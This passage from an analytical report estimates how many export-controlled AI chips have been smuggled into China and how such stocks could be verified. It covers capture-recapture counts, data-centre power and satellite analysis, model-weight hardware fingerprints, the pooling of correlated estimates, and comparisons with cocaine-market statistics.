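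Several errors would remain even with both lists in hand, and they do not all point the same way:

- The reporters may have searched the same websites and followed up the same tips, so sellers who advertise openly would appear on both lists and those who rely on private contacts would appear on neither. This makes the total too low.
- A dealer may trade under several names. If the lists really share 20 sellers but aliases hide half of the matches, the estimate will be 700 instead of 350.
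- The *Journal* counted distributors on online marketplaces and the *Times* counted stores. If these are partly different trades, a small overlap may only show that the reporters looked in different places.
- Some advertisements are fakes. A swindler who has no chips can still appear on both lists.

The sellers reporters spoke to, 25 for the *Journal* and 11 for the *Times*, would be easier to match and less likely to be fakes. But reporters talk to the dealers who are willing to talk, so sellers' unequal chances of being included would distort that comparison even more.

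### Counting operations and counting chips

The method works best for things that keep a stable identity and can turn up in unrelated records, such as sellers, brokers and data-centre sites. For brokers, court files and trade records would make a better pair of lists than two newspapers. Suppose prosecutors have named 30 brokers, an analyst finds 40 in shipping data, and six are on both lists. The estimate is then 200 brokers in total. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced could start the trade-record list once they were grouped by exporter. But prosecutors and C4ADS would have to work separately. If C4ADS searched for companies it had read about in indictments, or prosecutors opened cases because of its reports, some of the overlap would again come from referrals. As Jones and colleagues advise, each list should record the source and date of every name.

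To estimate the number of sites, an inspectorate might compare the data centres it found on satellite images with those it found by scanning networks. If it had 40 from the images, 30 from the scans and 24 on both lists, the estimated total would be 50, of which it had already found 46. This works only for sites that each method has some chance of finding. A government that wanted to hide chips would try to build sites that neither method could find, such as a hall inside a mountain with no internet connection, and the estimate would not count them.

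Even a good count of brokers would give only a rough estimate of chips, because operations differ so much in size. Epoch's 12 diversion cases range from 6 chips to about 80,000, with a mean of about 13,000 and a median of about 2,200. If the overlap method indicated 100 more operations, multiplying by the mean would add 1.3 million chips, while multiplying by the median would add 220,000. The unseen operations are probably smaller than the known ones, since big orders attract attention, but the overlap gives no information about how much smaller. Analysts in Peru estimated each region separately to reduce this sort of difference. An analyst of smuggling could likewise estimate large and small operations separately, but only two known cases exceed 10,000 chips, and neither is on both of Epoch's lists.

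Serial numbers would let an analyst estimate the number of chips directly. Suppose loan records list 5,000 smuggled chips, repair shops' records list 2,000, and 50 serial numbers are in both. The estimate is 200,000 chips. But chips travel together, and all 50 could come from a single rack of 72. Whitehead and colleagues raised a similar worry about trafficked people who travel with family or friends, since finding one often means finding all of them. The analyst would have to count racks or orders instead, and one shared rack is very little evidence for estimating a total.

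## Looking for power, buildings, networks and model traces

Hidden chips are of little use to their owner unless they run, and running chips use electricity, give off heat and produce results. Analysts can look for these effects without knowing who sold the chips or how they crossed a border, much as researchers test sewage to estimate drug use.

### Testing sewage for drugs

The body turns much of a dose of cocaine into a compound called benzoylecgonine, which leaves in urine. Chemists measure its concentration in sewage and calculate:

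cocaine used per day = concentration × daily flow × 1.05 ÷ share of a dose excreted as benzoylecgonine

The factor of 1.05 corrects for the difference in weight between the two molecules. In 2005 an Italian team led by Ettore Zuccato applied the method to the river Po, whose basin has about five million people. The river carried the equivalent of about 4 kg of cocaine a day, or 40,000 doses of 100 mg, far more than official figures implied.

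The method covers everyone connected to the sewer, including people who would never admit to drug use in a survey, and it can follow changes from day to day. But it cannot count users, because ten people taking one dose each look the same as one person taking ten. It also misses drugs in storage. The estimates depend heavily on the share of each dose that the body excretes. Zuccato's team assumed 45%, but later research put it nearer 29%, which raises every estimate by about half. Heroin is even harder to estimate because the body turns it into morphine, which hospitals also prescribe, so analysts have to subtract the prescribed morphine and attribute the rest to heroin.

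Estimates based on chips in use have the same weaknesses, including the need to subtract the lawful part.

### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI calculates the electricity that a group of chips needs in two steps:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computers use, and the 1.14 covers equipment outside the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

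A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, which comes to about 1,450 watts with the extra equipment. CoreWeave's disclosures gave nearly the same figure. So does xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW), according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Newer Nvidia chips do more work per watt and Huawei's do less:

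| Chips | IT power per H100e | Site with 10,000 H100e | Site with 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,450 watts | 20 MW | 200 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in racks of 72 | 840 watts | 12 MW | 120 MW |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | 2,100 watts | 29 MW | 290 MW |

The Huawei row uses Epoch AI's figures for a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and all three rows assume a PUE of 1.4. An electricity bill alone therefore leaves the computing power uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

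Power can still rule out some explanations, as with the Supermicro servers that reportedly went to OBON in Bangkok. Epoch lists 80,000 chips for this case, which at 1,450 watts each would need 116 MW for the computers alone, and more if many were Blackwells. Grunewald puts the data-centre capacity of all Thailand at only a few hundred megawatts, so it is hard to see how OBON could have run them all there. This does not show that the servers went to China, since they could have gone to a third country or never been unpacked.

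### What satellites can see

Rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, reviewed the technique in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The review concentrated on sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack these clear signs.

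By that standard, a site with 100,000 H100e should be recognisable whichever chips it uses, while one with 10,000 H100e falls below the range even with Huawei's power-hungry chips. By Pilz and colleagues' comparison, 20 MW would supply about 17,000 households. That is a lot for one building, but a factory may use as much.

Once analysts have found a site, they count its cooling units and use the size and number of fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated a total of 210.5 MW from seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost the same figure. In other cases with a reference value, Epoch's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch had adjusted its model using the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate on new sites. Epoch expects 80% of its power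 estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Mistaking the type of equipment produces much larger errors. Epoch once took air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some sites have almost no visible equipment to count. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, have no obvious fans outside, but one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

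Satellite images are also more useful for measuring sites than for finding them. Epoch usually starts its search with a company announcement, a news report or a commercial database. It found Amazon's sites in Mississippi after a newspaper mentioned them and a search of one county turned up freshly cleared land. If a government kept its sites out of the news, analysts would have to search the whole country.

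### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Horinger is a favourable case because Huawei publicises the site and describes its equipment. In an Epoch AI study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined images of the site's three zones. The zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the North zone has too few cooling towers for dense AI hardware, so Cottier and Bye left it out. They estimated that cooling at the four finished buildings in the other zones could support 286 MW of IT power.

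They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when the blades move between the satellite's recording of one colour and the next. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in a data-centre directory, also counts cars parked outside one building. Three buildings were running by August 2026, and Epoch expects the fourth to start in December.

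Epoch multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger district. This reduces the total for four buildings to 216 MW, of which the three running buildings account for 170 MW.

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they noted that Horinger would hold about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026, a plausible share. The check is weak because they had used the same sales estimates to determine the mix of chips.

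The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip type. The same 170 MW could run about 117,000 H100e if the chips were H100s, or 200,000 H100e if they were Blackwells. Huawei has good reason to use its own chips, but if an unknown company owned the buildings, the images would be equally consistent with smuggled Nvidia chips.

### Sites missing from the databases

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, mainly from company announcements and rankings that owners enter voluntarily. They compared its total performance with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that it covered 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. The dataset included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

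Some of the gap comes from the dataset's definition, which includes a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one when it started work. By March 2025, a new cluster needed about 2,000 H100s to qualify. Some larger systems are missing because their owners never announced them, and anyone hiding chips would be in that group. China's 15% share of the dataset is therefore based only on systems that owners chose to reveal.

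Epoch AI relies more on satellite images for its newer database and estimates its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Even at 79% coverage, the database would be missing over 4 million of the world's more than 20 million H100e, six times the median smuggling estimate. Most of the missing capacity must be in lawful data centres that nobody has yet catalogued.

### Chips on a telecom network

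Anyone who connects to a computer over the internet can sometimes see what hardware it uses. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 Nvidia B300s, a Blackwell chip barred from sale to China, on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. According to Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, Lava found them through monitoring systems linked to the network. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, in *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), identifies the source as DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool for reporting chip performance that someone had left open without a password.

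Tom's Hardware reports in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* that Lava could not establish where the chips were. An address on the network does not identify the owner either, because a telecom company's network also connects its customers' machines. Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

The 32 chips found fill only four servers and amount to about 80 H100e. To estimate a total from them, an analyst would need to know how often operators leave the tool exposed. If a scan of lawful clusters of known size found that 1% of B300s were visible, 32 chips would suggest 3,200. However, all 32 probably belong to one operator who made one mistake, so they are closer to a single observation than to 32. An operator with something to hide can also set a password or disconnect the machines, so the exposure rate may be lower for smuggled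 chips than for lawful ones.

### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

A language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them to random values before training. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the starting values, which depend partly on the chip that generated them.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, used these traces to identify the hardware. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) describes the group as a non-profit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. A chip generates random values from a starting number called a seed, and splits the work among its processor cores. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the same seed gives a different arrangement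 of values on 148 cores than on 152. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for those that best matched the published weights.

With so many attempts, some combinations will match by luck. The best of n random attempts should score about √(2 × ln n) standard deviations above the average, or roughly 7.7 for 6 trillion. Unemployment Labs puts the figure at about 8. The strongest matches in the six models it identified scored between 49 and 1,385, too high for chance to be a plausible explanation. The group also reproduced two of the matches on physical Blackwell chips.

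The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But 24 models are too few to rule out a modest error rate, since a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all of them right about one time in twenty.

The six models come from four companies. The last column gives the group's best estimate of the number of Blackwell chips in each final training run:

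| Developer | Model | Released | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax | M3 | June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | Same seed as K3, no separate estimate |

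The group estimated how many chips each run needed by dividing the run's total computation by what one chip can do in two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash) at 35% of its peak speed. Together the runs needed about 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells, or 16,500 to 23,000 H100e. That is 3–5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025, but it covers only the final runs, not all the chips the companies had. For DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

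The traces identify the chip that created the starting values. Unemployment Labs infers that the same kind of chip did the training, which is likely but not certain. Specially configured AMD hardware could also have produced the patterns. The group ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other models.

Unlike fingerprints of individual chips, model traces identify only a class of chip, and they do not show where the chip was. Chinese companies could generally rent Blackwells abroad until November 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about 36,000 were going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance. A trace could therefore come from a legal rental or a smuggled server. Documents can be more specific. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the rack Gigabyte traced to a Malaysian customer was among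 restricted chips at a particular Chinese data centre.

Developers can also avoid leaving a trace. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) adds that Washington expected the company to remove the technical signs of American chips. The V4 models came out two months later with these traces intact, so DeepSeek may not have known about them. It now knows, and a developer could avoid leaving them by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor or an older chip.

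A developer's newer chips can leave little trace in a model even when the developer isn't trying to hide them. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from an older generation of Nvidia chips, and only a small part of the model matches the newer Blackwell chips, the B200 or B300. Recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu also match the older generation, but this doesn't show that those companies have no Blackwells. The method doesn't work on models whose developers never publish the weights.

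### Working back from workloads

ChinaTalk published an estimate of how many chips China would need for all the AI work it does. The author added up chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance, and calculated that together they would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He then made three further steps:

- Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work requires 431,000 installed H100e.
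- Training uses about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each provides 2,336 hours, so training requires another 128,000 H100e. This brings the total to about 558,000.
- Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 is about 2.8 million.

A colleague had added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing power and reached 2.7 million. The two had not shared their figures beforehand. Still, the agreement is weak evidence, because the 20% is mostly a judgement based on conversations. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The author acknowledges this and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

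The last step also appears to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or idle between training runs. If 20% is the share of the whole fleet that is running, only the number of running chips should be divided by 0.2. That number is 237,000 for serving users plus 34,000 for training (298 million ÷ 8,760 hours), which gives a fleet of about 1.4 million H100e, half the published estimate.

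The author allows 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-related and industrial systems, but is least confident about this number because military use leaves almost no public trace. A state hiding chips from inspectors would probably use them for this kind of secret work.

### The hidden remainder

Power, buildings and workloads indicate how many chips a country uses, whether or not it obtained them legally, so an analyst has to subtract the legal ones to find the rest. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, which it calculates would be about a third of China's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million and a legal stock of about 1.3 million. Subtracting 1.3 million from ChinaTalk's estimate of the total, 1.9 to 5.6 million, leaves 600,000 to 4.3 million. That remainder could include chips rented abroad, since the workloads may run in other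 countries.

An owner can also make a hidden stock harder to see by splitting it among many sites. A stock of 660,000 H100s would need 66 sites of about 20 MW if each held 10,000 chips, or 660 sites of about 2 MW if each held 1,000, which could fit into ordinary buildings.

Dividing chips this way makes it harder to train one very large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. It matters much less for serving users, since separate machines can answer separate requests. Even training does not always need a large site. Unemployment Labs estimates that training Kimi K3 took no more than about 3,000 Blackwells, which would need roughly 9 megawatts including cooling. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese university and institute purchases would need about 80 kilowatts, about as much as 70 households.

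## Combining estimates that share sources

The methods described so far give very different totals for smuggled chips, from about 60,000 H100e for one route through Malaysia to 1.5 million chips for the whole trade with China. Analysts call it triangulation when they compare estimates from different kinds of evidence. It works because two methods with separate sources are unlikely to have the same error. If they share sources, an error in those sources can make both estimates wrong even when they agree.

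The procedure has five steps:

1. List every estimate, with its unit, dates and coverage.
2. Trace each one back to its raw evidence, such as an indictment, a newspaper interview or a customs record.
3. Mark every input that appears in more than one estimate, including borrowed assumptions.
4. Pool the estimates, allowing for what they share.
5. Report any remaining disagreement and its possible causes, because an average would hide it.

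### Tracing the chip estimates

The Information reported that a broker who called himself William had arranged a $120 million sale of 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist cite the sale as evidence of large-scale smuggling in 2024, and Epoch AI lists it in both its table of diverted chips and its table of resold chips. A reader could therefore find the sale in four places and count it as four separate pieces of evidence.

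Tracing the main estimates in the same way gives this picture:

| Estimate | Main evidence | Borrowed from another estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | Press reports on dealers, and their own search of online listings | Nothing |
| ChinaTalk, through 2025 | The *Financial Times* report on the H20 ban, and the Supermicro indictment | The 2024 total, from Grunewald and Fist |
| Epoch AI, resale | The same press reports, and the *Financial Times* report | Ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and their sales, from Grunewald and Fist |
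| Epoch AI, diversion | Indictments and press investigations, including Supermicro and Megaspeed | Nothing from the other chip estimates |
| Malaysian customs gap | Chinese and Malaysian trade records | Nothing |
| SemiAnalysis | Tracking of chips made and installed | Nothing |

ChinaTalk copied its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, so the two count as one estimate for that year. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both depend on the Supermicro case, which accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch's list. If a court found that far fewer servers had reached China, both totals would fall. Epoch also thanks the people behind the other two estimates for their comments, which probably caught mistakes but also mean that Epoch did not work independently of them.

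ChinaTalk's estimate of the total computing power available to China appears to have a stronger check. Its count of chips and a colleague's separate estimate from workloads both came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. Even if that total is right, it is weak evidence about smuggling, which contributes only 452,000 H100e, or 16%. Doubling the smuggled amount would raise the total to about 3.3 million, well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

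A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, excluding those rented abroad, is about 1.8 million. The comparison would be worth pursuing because the officials presumably did not base their figure on American newspaper reports, but an analyst would first have to learn which precision they used and whether they counted smuggled machines.

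### Pooling Epoch's two results

Epoch AI's diversion model has a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and its resale model has one of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Both intervals extend much further above the median than below it because the errors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and makes the intervals nearly symmetrical, so analysts usually pool such estimates on a log scale.

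With equal weights, the pooled median is the geometric midpoint of the two models' medians:

√(530,000 × 700,000) = 609,000

To find the width of the pooled interval, the analyst first needs the standard deviation of each estimate in logs. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so:

σ₁ = ln(1,600,000 ÷ 180,000) ÷ 3.29 = 0.66

σ₂ = ln(2,300,000 ÷ 230,000) ÷ 3.29 = 0.70

The standard deviation of the pooled estimate, σ, then follows from:

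σ² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂) ÷ 4

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. When ρ is 0, σ is 0.48, and the interval runs from 609,000 divided by 2.2 to 609,000 multiplied by 2.2. When ρ is 0.5, σ is 0.59 and the factor is 2.6.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion alone | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
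| Resale alone | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Pooled on a log scale, independent | 609,000 | 275,000–1.35 million |
| Pooled on a log scale, correlation 0.5 | 609,000 | 230,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch's published blend | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The interval that allows for correlation is hardly narrower than the one for diversion alone. In general, n equally good estimates whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other are as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two estimates are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, five are equivalent to 1.7, and any larger number is equivalent to fewer than two.

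The correlation of 0.5 is a judgement. It could be lower because the five names on both of Epoch's lists account for only about 6% of the chips on the diversion list, and because each model depends mainly on a different guess, the detection rate for diversion and sales per dealer for resale. It could be higher because the chips in the *Financial Times* report may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment, and because both models would miss a buyer, such as a military laboratory, that arranged its own imports without reporters or prosecutors noticing. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

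Epoch's simulation instead drew a total from each model and averaged the two, with more weight on diversion. If one draw gives 200,000 for diversion and 2 million for resale, their ordinary average is 1.1 million, but their geometric mean is 632,000. Occasional very high draws therefore pull Epoch's median up. With equal weights and independent draws, averaging gives a median of about 680,000, and the extra weight on diversion lowers it towards the published 660,000.

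Averaging also narrows the interval, since a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other. Epoch acknowledges both effects. Its published interval is close to what independent draws would produce. With a correlation of 0.5, equal-weight averaging would give an interval of roughly 240,000 to 1.7 million H100e. The choice of method moves the median by about 50,000 H100e, which is small compared with the uncertainty. It matters more at the low end, where allowing for shared errors lowers the smallest plausible total by about 50,000 H100e.

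Pooling assumes that both models differ from the truth only by random error. An analyst who suspects that one model is wrong, but does not know which, should instead mix the two distributions by taking half the draws from each. The mixture keeps the extremes of both and gives an interval of about 195,000 to 1.9 million.

Epoch's two medians differ by a factor of only 1.3, whereas independent estimates with errors this large would differ by more than a factor of 1.9 about half the time. The closeness could easily be luck, but shared evidence would also produce it. The SemiAnalysis figure of 1 million to 1.5 million chips differs more from Epoch's medians, and this difference is more informative because the figure comes from separate evidence. Either Epoch's models miss a large part of the trade, or SemiAnalysis has counted chips in unreported data centres outside China as smuggled. Averaging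 the two figures would not help to settle which explanation is right, but inspecting data centres in Southeast Asia would.

### Cocaine made and cocaine used

American drug agencies ran into the same problem when they tried to measure the cocaine supply. The Cocaine Working Group's *Estimate of Cocaine Availability in the United States* describes two calculations by a panel that included the CIA and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The supply-side calculation started with coca fields in satellite images, converted them into cocaine and subtracted seizures and other countries' consumption. The demand-side calculation used estimates of how much Americans consumed. In metric tons of pure cocaine, they gave:

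| Year | Supply side | Demand side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 441 | 301 | 140 |
| 1997 | 380 | 275 | 105 |
| 1998 | 294 | 267 | 27 |
| 1999 | 242 | 271 | −29 |
| 2000 | 246 | 259 | −13 |
| 2001 | 266 | 259 | 7 |

The group averaged the two columns to get its best estimate for each year. The supply and demand estimates used mostly separate data, but their close agreement in 2001, a difference of 7 tons, is weaker evidence than it suggests. To reach the supply figure for that year, the group subtracted 385 tons for consumption outside the United States, which it called its least precise input. A 20% error there would shift the result by 77 tons. The demand figures for 2000 and 2001 were also projections from 1999.

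The agreement also depended heavily on the share of cocaine that Colombian laboratories were assumed to extract from coca leaf. Analysts had assumed 45%, but the Drug Enforcement Administration had recently found that it was about 69%. At the old rate, the supply estimate for 2000 would have been about 40 tons instead of 246, against a demand estimate of 259. The group warned readers not to draw conclusions from year-to-year changes.

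The large gap in 1996 was more informative. The group suspected that Peruvian farmers had abandoned many fields without picking the leaves, so satellites would have detected coca that nobody turned into cocaine. The group also had no purity measurements for that year. Its 1996 average of 371 tons hides both the gap and these problems.

Estimates of the same crop can move in opposite directions. From 1999 to 2001, the US government's estimate of Colombia's coca fields rose from 122,500 to 169,800 hectares, while the United Nations' estimate fell from 160,100 to 144,800. In *Reducing Drug Trafficking Revenues and Violence in Mexico* (RAND, 2010), Kilmer, Caulkins and colleagues attribute such differences to the satellite images and to assumptions about yields and eradication.

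A worldwide gap between cocaine supply and consumption remains even after correcting seizures for purity. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts 2024 production at 4,100 tons (range 3,800 to 4,700). Subtracting about 1,670 tons of seizures leaves about 2,430 tons. UN News (2026) reports 25 million users that year, which implies about 97 grams each. At 100 milligrams a dose, that is 2.7 doses a day for every user, including people who used cocaine only once. Even the bottom of the production range implies 2.3 doses a day.

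The gap has also been widening. According to UNODC's *Global cocaine market*, the amount theoretically available for consumption may have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, while the number of users grew more slowly. Dawn reports a rise from 17 million to 25 million users in the ten years to 2023. UNODC suggests that people may be using more heavily, or that the drug has reached new markets its data do not yet cover. It is also possible that production was overestimated, harvests spoiled, or cocaine was stockpiled. These explanations would have quite different implications for policy.

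### Numbers with no source

Some estimates share a source, but other widely quoted figures have no source that anyone can find. The US government's 2006 drug strategy stated that Mexican traffickers earned $13.8 billion a year from sales to the United States, 61% of it from cannabis, but gave no calculation. Campaigners for and against legalising cannabis both repeated the share of about 60%, since a large number suited either case.

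Kilmer and colleagues exposed the error by working out how much consumption the figure implied. At a wholesale price of $880 a kilogram near the border, cannabis revenue of $8.57 billion would have required more than 9,700 tons of Mexican cannabis a year. Since Mexico supplied at most about two-thirds of the American market, total consumption would have been at least 14,500 tons. After allowing for users who don't report their use in surveys, that came to almost 4.5 joints a day for every person who had used cannabis in the past month.

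Their own estimate, based on consumption, put cannabis at 15–26% of traffickers' export revenue. Their total for cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine was $5.1 billion, close to the government's $5.3 billion, so nearly all the disagreement came from cannabis. In September 2010 the White House drug policy office publicly distanced itself from the 60% figure.

Max Singer had used the same kind of test decades earlier in *The vitality of mythical numbers*, a 1971 essay reprinted in The Arizona Skeptic (1992). Officials and researchers commonly believed that heroin addicts stole $2 billion to $5 billion of property a year in New York City. They usually multiplied 100,000 addicts by a $30-a-day habit to get $1.1 billion a year, then multiplied that by about four because dealers in stolen goods paid only a quarter of what the goods were worth.

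Singer estimated the total value of theft in New York, by addicts and everyone else. He allowed 1% of the city's $15 billion of retail sales for shoplifting, or $150 million, and 500,000 burglaries at $200 each, or $100 million. With muggings, the total was about $300 million. Addicts could not have stolen more than all thieves together, so the accepted figure for theft by addicts was roughly ten times too high. Singer also argued that there were probably about 70,000 street addicts, since 100,000 would have had to steal more than the evidence supported.

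He gave a more blatant example in a footnote. In the early 1950s a Senate committee reported that Americans gambled $20 billion a year illegally. A staff member later explained that one source had said $12 billion and another $30 billion, and that the committee had picked $20 billion "as the balance of the two". Pooling these two guesses on a log scale would have given almost the same figure, their geometric mean of about $19 billion, along with a respectable-looking interval.

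Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, found that common estimates of the number of addicts still implied more of some property crimes than actually took place. In passages that the blog Fabius Maximus (2009) reproduces, he gave three reasons why nobody corrected the estimates. A large constituency wanted to keep the numbers high and none wanted to keep them accurate, scholars lacked interest, and, most importantly, hardly any decision depended on the numbers.

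Chip smuggling differs in some of these respects. Nvidia has reason to want a low figure and supporters of tighter controls have reason to want a high one, so each side has a motive to check the other. Grunewald and Fist, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI publish their assumptions, so anyone can change an input and recalculate. Their figures are not mythical in Singer's sense, though they are uncertain.

Estimates can lose their uncertainty when others cite them. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, states that "an estimated 140,000" advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. That is Grunewald and Fist's median without its range, which ran from about 17,000 to 780,000. On the same page, the group says that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, which was the US Commerce Department's figure and the lowest of several estimates.

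A source can also repeat a number but misstate what it measures. Colombia Reports' *Cocaine trafficking* (2025) says that 25 million users consumed almost 3,708 tons of cocaine in 2023, but that was the amount produced, much of which authorities seized.

Singer's test also applies to the chip totals. At $30,000 each, Epoch's median of 466,000 chips would have cost about $14 billion, equivalent to between five and six schemes the size of the one in the Supermicro indictment. The 1.5 million chips that Tom's Hardware derived from the SemiAnalysis figure would have cost $45 billion, or eighteen such schemes. Neither is impossible, particularly if The Information is right about a $7.5 billion operation, but the second total would require much more undiscovered crime.

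### Telling a cross-check from a repetition

A reader who meets two matching figures can look for several signs that one really tests the other:

- They lead back to different documents. The customs gap comes from government trade records and the diversion list from prosecutors and reporters, so a false indictment would not affect the gap. Ten articles quoting the same median are still one estimate.
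- They measure the same thing. The Malaysian gap covers one route, Epoch's total covers all routes, and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million includes chips rented abroad. A match between any two of these would be a coincidence.
- The analysts finished one before they saw the other, and then left both alone. Epoch's model of Nvidia's shipments fails this test, because Epoch adjusted its prices after comparing its count with Nvidia's.
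- They would not all move if one source collapsed, as ChinaTalk's and Epoch's totals would if the Supermicro case did.
- They remain plausible in everyday units, such as joints per day, megawatts or the number of criminal schemes required.
- They still carry their dates and ranges. A figure quoted without either has usually passed through several hands, and the quickest way to find out is to look for the calculation behind it.

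## Checking a declared stock

Under a treaty on AI chips, each government would give inspectors a list of the chips it held and where it kept them. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the listed chips exist and whether the government holds any others. Nuclear inspectors call these two questions correctness and completeness. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency recall settling on the terms in the office of Hans Blix, who then ran the agency. They debated whether a correct declaration was automatically complete and decided that it was not.

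### Sampling the list

Inspectors can test correctness without checking every chip. If they pick n entries at random from a list of N, each false entry has a chance of n ÷ N of being in the sample. The chance of catching at least one of D false entries is therefore about:

P = 1 − (1 − n ÷ N)^D

Suppose a government declares 10,000 servers, but 100 of them are dummies and the real machines are elsewhere. Checking 300 servers at random would catch at least one dummy 95% of the time. If there were only 10 dummies, the same sample would catch one 26% of the time, and inspectors would have to check about 2,600 servers to reach 95%. The length of the list matters much less than the share of it that is false. With 100,000 servers and 1,000 dummies, checking 300 would still catch at least one 95% of the time.

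The formula assumes that an inspector who looks at a dummy recognises it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that dummy servers with genuine labels fooled US auditors. If inspectors recognised only half of the dummies they checked, 300 checks would find at least one 78% of the time, and inspectors would need about 600 checks to reach 95%.

Declared sites can also hold chips that are not on the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes several hiding places, including declared server rooms, rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and secret rooms. Staff could also move chips during an inspection to areas already inspected. Inspectors may find these chips because they are already in the building and can compare its electricity use with the needs of the declared chips. If the listed chips need 12 MW and the site draws 20 MW, the operator has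 to explain the other 8 MW.

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared site by sampling the declared list. Even if they checked all 10,000 listed servers and found every entry true, the government could still have another 100,000 chips in a building it had never declared.
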